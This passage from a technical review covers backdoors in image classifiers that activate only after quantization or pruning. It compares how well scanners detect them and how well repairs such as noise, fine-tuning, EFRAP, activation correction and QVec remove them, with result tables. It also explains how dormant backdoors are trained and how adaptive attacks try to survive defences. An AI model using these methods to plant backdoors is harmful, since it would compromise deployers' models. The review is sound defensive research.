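|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.49 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.78 |
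| ResNet-18 | 0.77 → 0.99 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.42 → 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.84 |

The scans were often close to guessing before compression, but they worked well afterward. After pruning, Neural Cleanse also identified the correct target label as reliably as it detected the backdoor.

Tian and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that scanning after compression reliably detects the backdoor. They also pruned the models designed for a range of pruning rates, using a rate of 0.4. MNTD and Neural Cleanse both did well on ResNet-18 and MobileNet, but on VGG-16 the AUC was 0.68 for MNTD and 0.18 for Neural Cleanse, even though the backdoor was active. They didn't report scans of compressed GTSRB models.

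A pruned model is an ordinary 32-bit network with some parts missing, so both scanners ran on it without changes. Tian and colleagues left Neural Cleanse out of the quantization tests because it finds its patches by following gradients, and rounding makes those gradients zero almost everywhere. They suggest that the straight-through estimator, which lets training ignore the rounding step, might solve this, but they didn't try it.

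Ma and colleagues had less success with MNTD and ABS. They tested MNTD on 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10. It flagged nearly all of them as backdoored, and its AUC was about 0.50 before quantization and 0.47 after. They tested ABS on 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG-16 models for each of three datasets, and it failed to detect the backdoors both before and after quantization.

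They attribute these failures mainly to the 8-bit format. MNTD learns from the output scores of 32-bit models, while an 8-bit model's scores are integers between −128 and 127. For ABS, the narrow range may give harmless neurons the same extreme values as those that carry the backdoor.

The 8-bit output format can't fully explain these failures, because both scanners also missed ordinary backdoors at full precision. Ma and colleagues found that ABS needed backdoors planted by altering an extremely high share of the training images, such as 50%, while theirs used 1.5%. MNTD's failure may have been specific to the network, since VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is the one combination where Tian and colleagues couldn't get it to detect ordinary backdoors either. Their near-perfect results with MNTD on quantized ResNet-18 and MobileNet models suggest that 8-bit output doesn't inherently prevent detection. Multiplying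 the integers by the last layer's scale factor would turn them back into ordinary scores.

The practical objections are stronger. Ma and colleagues wrote that to run Neural Cleanse or ABS on a .tflite file, the user would have to extract the weights, match them to the network's architecture and emulate the toolkit's arithmetic, and that no available tool did this. Each quantization setting could need its own emulator. Without one, their PC would take 100 minutes to run 1,000 images through the model once, and a scanner runs images through it many times.

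Deployers who use ExecuTorch can avoid much of this work by scanning the quantized model before they export it. But gradients remain a problem for Neural Cleanse, and MNTD still needs new reference models for each kind of network and task.

Some backdoor variants also pass these scanners after compression, so a clean result lowers the risk without ruling a backdoor out.

### Five defences that failed after quantization

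*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) seems to contradict the advice to scan after compression. It reports that converting models to 8 bits reduced the detection rate of five defences to zero, while the backdoors kept working more than 99% of the time.

Pandey and Ye planted ordinary backdoors, active from the start, in ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB by stamping a white square, 3 pixels wide, on 10% of the training images. They applied Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning at full precision, at 8 bits and at a simulated 4 bits. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for altered images that stand out in the model's internal signals, while Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

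Only Neural Cleanse detected anything at full precision, once on each dataset, so the drop to zero means two lost detections out of ten tests. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor on GTSRB but not on CIFAR-10, where quantization had cut the network's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

The other four methods may have had little chance of detecting the backdoor. Pandey and Ye say they used standard settings without much tuning, and in their published procedure each defence receives only clean images. STRIP needs an image containing the trigger, and Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need altered training images. If the experiments followed the procedure exactly, these three methods had nothing to detect at any precision.

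The patch sizes Neural Cleanse found help explain why it failed. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the attacker's label had a patch size of 215.6, well below the median of 282.1. At 8 bits, every label listed had the same size, 27.9. Pandey and Ye attribute this to a distorted loss surface that the search can't navigate. A simpler possibility is that the search received no usable gradients from the quantized model. The search tries both to produce the chosen label and to keep the patch small. Without gradients for the first goal, it would only shrink the patch, which works the same way for every label, so every search would end at the same size.

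Tian and colleagues left Neural Cleanse out of their quantization tests because it needs gradients, which an 8-bit model does not readily provide. It did detect backdoors in four of Ma and colleagues' quantized models, probably because their emulator stores the rounded numbers in a form that ordinary training software can handle. The three sets of results mostly agree that Neural Cleanse can find a backdoor in a quantized model, though not reliably, and that it fails on the 8-bit version unless the gradient problem is solved first.

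The 8-bit test was also mild. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally converts fully connected layers but not convolutional ones, and ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer. Most of the network probably stayed at 32 bits, which would explain why clean accuracy and the attack success rate each changed by less than 0.1 points. This makes the scanner's failure look even more like a software problem than a loss of information about the backdoor.

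Pandey and Ye acknowledge that they tested one attack and one network architecture. They also don't report results for clean models, so the scanners' false alarm rates in this study are unknown. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a scanner can stop working on a quantized model without an error message. A deployer could guard against this by planting an ordinary backdoor in a test model, quantizing it and checking that the scanner finds it.

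Pandey and Ye first recommend running defences before quantization. That makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, which is already active at full precision, where the scanners work best. But an attack with a dormant backdoor relies on the deployer scanning only before quantization. Pandey and Ye also recommend testing the exact configuration that will be deployed, so their advice is compatible with that of the other two groups if the deployer scans both before and after quantization.

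Another suggested defence is to watch for changes in the model's behaviour after quantization. This would do little against a dormant backdoor until an attacker used it, because the quantized model classifies ordinary images almost the same way as the original.

### Scanning by the distributor

Tian and colleagues propose that distributors, such as online repositories, scan models for deployers who lack the computing power to do so. The distributor would compress each submitted model in a range of common ways, scan every version and publish the methods and settings it had checked. A deployer who used one of the listed methods and settings would know that the scans had covered the same kind of compression.

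This arrangement makes more efficient use of scanners that require heavy computation. MNTD needs 4,096 reference models for one network and task. The distributor can train them once and reuse them for every later submission of the same type, while a single deployer would have to train them all to check one download. The distributor also has the resources to build emulators for the main toolkits.

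The list of configurations to scan would have to be specific, because some backdoors activate only with a particular back end, set of calibration images or pruning rate. A scan of the desktop version of Tian's quantized models would have found no active backdoor, and a scan of only the lowest and highest pruning rates could miss a backdoor designed to activate between them.

Scanning more versions of a model also raises the chance of a false alarm. Two PyTorch settings, three TensorFlow Lite settings and three pruning rates already make eight versions. If each scan wrongly flagged 10% of clean models and the errors were independent, 57% of clean models would fail at least one scan. Versions of the same model probably tend to fail together, which would lower the figure. A distributor would still need a much stricter threshold, so it would miss more backdoors.

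A distributor could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing the compressed files it has scanned. The deployer would then run the file that passed the test, with no further conversion that could activate a backdoor. This would work for common formats, such as 8-bit models for phones, but not for a deployer who needs an unusual pruning rate or has to retrain the model first.

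## Experiments in removing the backdoor

If quantization activates a backdoor because the trainer has arranged for the rounding errors to point the same way, disrupting that arrangement should stop the backdoor from activating. Each attempted repair therefore also tests this explanation. The test is convincing only if the model stays accurate, because a large enough disruption destroys the backdoor along with the rest of what the model has learned.

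### Random noise before quantization

The simplest repair is to add a little random noise to the weights before converting the model. In the earlier example with a scale factor of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3. If the deployer first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the weight falls below 0.25 about 37% of the time and rounds to 0.2 instead. Its rounded value then averages about 0.263, which reduces the average error from 0.04 to about 0.003. In a layer with 1,000 such weights that each receive an input of 1, the total error drops from 40 to about 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Audio engineers use the same technique, called dither, to keep rounding from distorting quiet sounds.

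Ma and colleagues added noise to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with their two-stage method. A small amount removed the backdoor and hardly changed clean accuracy. Almost all the quantized weights stayed within one step of their original integers, for example moving from 54 to 53 or 55. With more noise, the attack success rate rose again, and with still more, both it and clean accuracy fell.

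Ma and colleagues explain the rebound by the second training stage, which hides the backdoor with small, precise changes to the weights. Moderate noise undoes much of this hiding, so the backdoor becomes active even at full precision, and quantization preserves it. They checked the full-precision model at this noise level and found that it had begun to respond to the square. The strongest noise damages the whole network, including the backdoor.

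The rebound makes it hard for a deployer to choose the amount of noise. Clean accuracy was about as good during the rebound as when the backdoor was gone, and a deployer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. Counting how many integers move by more than one step might give a rough upper limit on the noise, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Hong and colleagues got the opposite result with a jointly trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They added noise of the same size as the errors caused by 8-bit or 4-bit rounding, but the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time after quantization, averaged over ten runs. When they tested the noise against their other attack, which ruins accuracy, it brought the 8-bit network back to 92% accuracy but the 4-bit network to only 13%.

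Yang, Tsai and Yu provide the most useful comparison in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. They varied the noise for two attacks on the same kinds of network. One was the joint training from Hong's group. The other was an image version of the language-model attack by Egashira and colleagues, which plants an ordinary backdoor and then hides it with projected gradient descent, much as two-stage training does. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rates after quantization were:

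| Standard deviation of the noise | Plant, then hide, 8 bits | Joint training, 8 bits | Plant, then hide, 4 bits | Joint training, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.0001 | 7.9% | 98.2% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 0.001 | 6.8% | 65.3% | 31.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.01 | 43.1% | 25.6% | 67.7% | 97.3% |

The training method clearly affects how much noise it takes to remove a backdoor. At 8 bits, the smallest amount of noise nearly removed the backdoor trained with projected gradient descent and had no effect on the other. This may be because projected gradient descent leaves many weights at the edge of a rounding cell, where very little noise changes how they round. The columns for that attack also show the rebound that Ma and colleagues saw. At 4 bits, where rounding cells are much wider, it took more noise to have any effect.

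Noise also affected joint training differently across networks. At 8 bits and a noise level of 0.001, the success rate was 98.4% for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 but only 4.9% for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet.

These results make the conflict between the two earlier papers less surprising, but they don't fully resolve it. In a layer with a scale factor of 0.01, rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is between the two largest noise levels in the table. At those levels, Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 65% and 26% for joint training, compared with 99% in the original experiment. The comparison is rough because each layer of a real network has its own scale factor, and neither paper gives the noise as a fraction of it. Settling the question would require scaling the noise to each layer and applying it to both kinds of backdoor in the same network.

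### Fine-tuning the whole model

In tests by Hong and colleagues, fine-tuning every layer on a small part of the training data removed both the backdoor and the attack that ruins accuracy. They suggest that the attacks push a model into an unstable region, where small weight changes have large effects, and that fine-tuning moves it back out. Their measurements only partly support this. The trace of the second-derivative matrix, a measure of this sensitivity, was higher on average in backdoored ResNet-18 networks than in clean ones, but in backdoored VGG-16 networks it was about half as high as in clean ones.

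Li and colleagues repeated the test on three attacks. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for 50 passes on clean, labelled images amounting to 5% of the training data, then quantized them. All the attacks had success rates above 96% without fine-tuning. With it, the rates were:

| Dataset and format | Tian's attack (joint) | Hong's attack (joint) | Ma's attack (two-stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 1.7% | 3.1% | 99.0% |
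| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 8.3% | 4.0% | 98.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | 6.0% | 8.9% | 97.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits | 94.4% | 5.1% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning worked against backdoors planted by joint training in five of six cases, but had no useful effect on those planted by two-stage training. The attack by Ma and colleagues was more durable than they had expected, as they had thought retraining would remove the backdoor.

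*Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) suggests why fine-tuning can fail. The released model already classifies ordinary images well, so training on more of them barely changes the weights that carry the backdoor. If the attack used two-stage training, the quantized model also contains a complete ordinary backdoor, and fine-tuning must push many weights into different rounding cells to remove it. A more aggressive form of fine-tuning, which looks for weights that tolerate small changes, cut the two-stage attack's success rate to 6.5% at 8 bits on CIFAR-10 but left it at 96.8% on Tiny ImageNet.

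A deployer may not be able to fine-tune the model. Hong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires training data and computing power, and that someone with enough of both could train a low-precision model from scratch without the supplier. Ma and colleagues add that people who download a model often lack the expertise to fine-tune it.

For small networks, the need for computing power is the weakest of these objections. Five percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 2,500 images, and 50 passes through them take about as much computation as two and a half passes through the full set. Labelled photographs are likely to be harder to get than the computing power.

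### EFRAP: choosing a different rounding

EFRAP, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, changes the rounding directly. It came from an experiment on ResNet-18 networks with the two-stage backdoor, in which the researchers "flipped" some of the weights by rounding them in the opposite direction from the usual rule. Flipping the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Flipping those with the smallest errors reduced it less.

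The earlier four-weight example shows why flipping can work. The weights of 0.26 all round up to 0.3, which gives "speed limit" a score of 1.2 against 1.1 for "stop". Rounding just two of them down to 0.2 lowers the score to 1.0, and the model classifies the image as "stop" again. Flipping also adds the least error to weights whose rounding errors are already large. Rounding 0.26 down instead of up increases the size of its error from 0.04 to 0.06, whereas rounding 0.29 down increases it from 0.01 to 0.09.

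At 4 bits, this crude flipping sometimes badly damaged clean accuracy. EFRAP therefore searches for a set of flips that keeps each layer working normally on ordinary images. It processes one layer at a time:

1. For each weight, it records the usual rounding direction and the size of the error, E.
2. It gives each weight a number C between 0 and 1, where 0 means "round down" and 1 means "round up". C starts at the weight's position between its two neighbouring values, so a weight of 0.26 starts at 0.6.
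3. It runs a small set of unlabelled images through the model and adjusts the C values to reduce a loss.
4. It rounds a weight up if its final C is above 0.5 and down otherwise.

The loss has three parts with equal weight:

Σ E × D(C, flipped direction) + (Wx − Q(W)x)² + Σ [1 − 4(C − ½)²]

The first part favours flipping, especially for weights with large errors. D is the cross-entropy between C and the opposite of the usual direction. The second part increases the loss when the layer's outputs for input signals x differ between its original weights W and its quantized weights Q(W). The third part is zero when C is 0 or 1 and largest at ½, which pushes each weight towards one direction or the other.

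Li and colleagues used 1% of the training images, or 500 for CIFAR-10. Quantizing a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. These are the results for ResNet-18, with ordinary rounding before the arrow and EFRAP after it:

| Measure, dataset and format | Tian's attack | Hong's attack | Ma's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 99.9% → 1.1% | 99.2% → 1.0% | 99.1% → 2.4% |
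| Attack success, CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 99.5% → 2.8% | 100% → 2.1% | 96.7% → 2.3% |
| Attack success, Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | 99.8% → 0.5% | 99.3% → 4.3% | 96.8% → 0.9% |
| Attack success, Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits | 98.3% → 2.4% | 98.7% → 1.7% | 96.4% → 0.6% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 88.6% → 91.5% | 91.7% → 93.3% | 85.2% → 86.5% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 90.3% → 90.9% | 88.6% → 92.7% | 81.3% → 85.2% |
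| Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | 56.3% → 57.0% | 54.6% → 55.5% | 55.9% → 58.5% |
| Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits | 50.4% → 55.3% | 44.2% → 54.8% | 47.0% → 57.5% |

In all twelve cases, EFRAP removed the backdoor almost completely and raised clean accuracy. It did equally well against Hong's 4-bit attack on AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, cutting the attack's success rate from at least 88.7% to at most 1.5%.

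EFRAP rounds each weight to one of the two nearest values the format can represent. Changing which of the two it picks was enough to deactivate three separately designed attacks, which is strong evidence that the backdoors depend on rounding.

The evidence is weaker that the defence works because it flips the largest errors. When Li and colleagues stopped weighting the first part of the loss by error size, the success rate of the 8-bit two-stage attack rose only from 2.4% to 3.0%. They also don't report results for a version that matches the layer outputs without favouring flips, so the second part of the loss, which does this matching, may account for most of the effect.

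Their test of an attacker who knows about EFRAP supports the same conclusion. The attacker trained a ResNet-18 whose backdoor, at 8 bits, had a success rate of 100% with ordinary rounding and 98.6% with every weight's rounding flipped, so flipping alone did not disable it. EFRAP still reduced the rate to 1.7%, probably because it chose a mixture of rounding directions that kept the layers close to the full-precision model, where the backdoor was dormant.

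Li and colleagues tried two more adaptive attacks. One flipped random weights during training, and the other ran EFRAP during training to train the backdoor to survive it. Neither evaded EFRAP without ruining the model's accuracy. The second attack used a shortened EFRAP at every fiftieth step, because running the full method at every step would have taken about 190 days on one graphics card. An attacker with more time and many cards could train against EFRAP more thoroughly.

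EFRAP did less well on a more accurate model. The two-stage network in the CIFAR-10 results was about 86% accurate at full precision, seven points below a clean one. Li and colleagues trained another network for longer, and it reached 93.0%. At 8 bits, EFRAP left this one with an attack success rate of 7.3% and lowered its clean accuracy by two points. The backdoor may not have been fully dormant before quantization, since they give the full-precision success rate as 9.2% in one place and 3.2% in another. If so, EFRAP couldn't be expected to remove it completely, because it steers the quantized model towards the full-precision one.

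EFRAP's results were more mixed in independent tests by Yang and colleagues. It usually worked, but the attack success rate was still 47.5% on one VGG-13 for CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on a 4-bit MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet, which had a clean accuracy of only 19.5%.

### Correcting the signals after quantization

Activation correction, the method in the *Purifying* paper, repairs an already quantized model. Li and colleagues began by comparing individual neurons in a ResNet-18 before and after quantization. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one weakened the backdoor. In the highest-ranked neurons, the distribution of activations shifted noticeably after quantization, while in the lowest-ranked ones it hardly changed. The shift was largest for images with the trigger, but it also occurred for ordinary images.

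A defender can therefore detect and correct part of the damage without knowing the trigger. The method feeds the same inputs into each layer of the full-precision model and its quantized copy, and adjusts the copy's weights until the outputs match. It needs no labels, and it works better if some of the defender's images contain the trigger, because the shift is clearer in them.

A second component imitates the effect of triggered images when the defender has only clean ones. Many networks have batch normalization layers, which store the average and variance of the signals they received in training. Training included triggered images, so they slightly affected these stored figures. The method slightly alters the signals from clean images to match the figures before it corrects each layer. This mainly makes the results more consistent. For the 8-bit two-stage attack on CIFAR-10, correction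 alone left the attack with a success rate of 2.2 ± 1.8%, and both components together left it with 1.6 ± 0.2%.

Using unlabelled images amounting to 5% of the training data, the method reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.1% or less in all twelve settings in the EFRAP table. Accuracy on clean images rose in every setting. Part of that rise is unrelated to the backdoor, because the method also raised the accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-18 without a backdoor from 91.3% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10. It did not change the accuracy of the 8-bit version.

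Li and colleagues also tested the repair on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with photographs 224 pixels wide. They used Hong's attack at 4 bits on two vision transformers. Before the repair, the attack success rates were above 99%, and one of the networks was 96.6% accurate on ordinary images. The repair lowered both attack success rates to about 0.6%. So both the attack and the repair can work on larger images than the tiny ones in most of the other quantization experiments.

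To test the defence against an adaptive attacker, they added a penalty during training for any difference between the full-precision and quantized signals, which left less of a shift to correct. The backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time without the defence and 1.7% of the time with it. They don't report trying stronger adaptive attacks.

### QVec: subtracting the change

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* presents QVec, which treats the weight changes from quantization as a direction that leads from the harmless model to the backdoored one. QVec moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction and then quantizes them again:

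δ = Q(W) − W, W′ = W − αδ

Here W is the full-precision weights, Q(W) is their quantized values, and α sets the size of the correction. The deployer runs the quantized version of W′.

In the four-weight example, δ is 0.04 for each weight. With α at 0.3, the correction lowers 0.26 to 0.248, which rounds to 0.2 and deactivates the backdoor. A weight of 0.29 has a δ of 0.01 and moves only to 0.287, so it still rounds to 0.3.

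More generally, if the scale factor s stays the same, QVec changes a weight's rounding exactly when

|δ| > s / (2(1 + α))

At α = 0.3, QVec flips the rounding of every weight whose rounding error exceeds about 38% of the scale factor, which is 23% of all weights if the errors are evenly spread. Li and colleagues also flipped the rounding of the weights with the largest errors in the experiment that led to EFRAP. Yang and colleagues describe QVec in terms of directions and don't draw this connection.

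Another experiment tested whether the direction of the correction matters by shuffling the values of δ within each layer, which keeps the correction the same size but applies each value to the wrong weight. The original correction worked best with α between 0.2 and 0.4, while the shuffled one needed an α of about 0.8 and was less effective. This fits the explanation based on arranged rounding and helps explain why random noise can work but has to be larger.

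These are the attack success rates before and after QVec, in tests where it had to keep at least 98% of the model's original clean accuracy:

| Dataset and network | Joint training, 8 bits | Joint training, 4 bits | Plant, then hide, 8 bits | Plant, then hide, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.2% → 0.4% | 97.5% → 1.7% | 97.5% → 0.5% | 97.5% → 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 96.6% → 0.4% | 96.6% → 10.1% | 97.0% → 0.1% | 96.6% → 0.9% |
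| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 96.7% → 5.2% | 97.9% → 14.3% | 97.3% → 0.2% | 97.3% → 18.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.7% → 1.5% | 99.0% → 1.9% | 98.0% → 0.1% | no usable α |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 97.5% → 1.5% | 90.2% → 1.4% | 98.0% → 0.2% | 98.2% → 1.7% |

QVec worked very well at 8 bits but less consistently at 4. In one case, no correction kept enough accuracy, so the procedure fell back to α = 0, which leaves the backdoor in place. Allowing the model to lose up to 5% of its accuracy lowered the attack success rate in that case to 10.0%. In the other cases, clean accuracy after quantization fell by at most 2.6 points and sometimes rose.

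These results may be too favourable because of how QVec chooses α. Among the values that keep the model accurate, it picks the one with the lowest attack success rate if triggered images are available, but a real deployer doesn't have those images. Seo and colleagues rule out this kind of tuning in their work on language models, where the defender has to fix every setting without seeing the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues don't report how much worse QVec would perform if α were chosen using clean accuracy alone.

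Yang and colleagues tested QVec against an adaptive attacker who trained extreme weights into each layer. This widened the rounding cells and was meant to make the correction coarser. QVec still cut the success rate from 91.9% to 8.0% at 8 bits on CIFAR-10, but the attack had lowered the model's clean accuracy to 61%, which few deployers would accept. A more worrying attacker would train the backdoor to survive the correction itself. Because QVec follows a fixed rule with one adjustable number, training such a backdoor might be easier than it was with EFRAP, but Yang and colleagues don't report trying it.

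### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Images | Extra training or optimisation | What the deployer changes | Adaptive attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none, except to check accuracy | none | weights before quantization | none |
| Whole-model fine-tuning | labelled, 5% of the training data in the main comparison | yes | weights before quantization | none |
| EFRAP | unlabelled, 1% | layer by layer | the quantizer's rounding step | three, all unsuccessful |
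| Activation correction | unlabelled, 5% | layer by layer | weights of the quantized model | one, unsuccessful |
| QVec | a small labelled set to check accuracy | none, only a search for α | weights before quantization | one, unsuccessful |

Noise, fine-tuning and QVec work with an unmodified converter, which suits a small developer using a standard toolkit. EFRAP has to control the rounding. In principle, a deployer could still use the normal converter by first setting each full-precision weight to the value EFRAP chose. The converter would then round each weight to that same value, as long as the scale factor didn't change. Activation correction can follow any quantizer, but the deployer must be able to edit the quantized weights.

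EFRAP and activation correction have the best evidence, because they worked against all three of the main attacks, including the two-stage attack that survived fine-tuning. QVec is simpler, but its published tests don't include Tian's attack or the original two-stage attack. The researchers who invented each defence also designed the adaptive attacks against it, and someone trying harder might break it.

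### Backdoors activated by pruning

None of these papers tests its remedy on a backdoor that pruning activates. The closest experiment is by Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models after 2:4 pruning and found that the backdoor survived.

The rounding remedies probably wouldn't work against backdoors activated by pruning. EFRAP chooses between rounding up and rounding down, a choice that pruning doesn't involve. QVec's formula can still be applied, but it does very little. Pruning changes a deleted weight w to 0, so δ is −w and the correction turns w into (1 + α)w. The pruning tool then still deletes the slightly larger weight, unless it was already close to the cutoff.

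Activation correction looks more promising because it requires only a harmless original model and a compressed copy whose remaining weights can be adjusted. Those weights would have to reproduce the suppressing effect of the deleted ones, which could be difficult after heavy pruning because far fewer weights remain.
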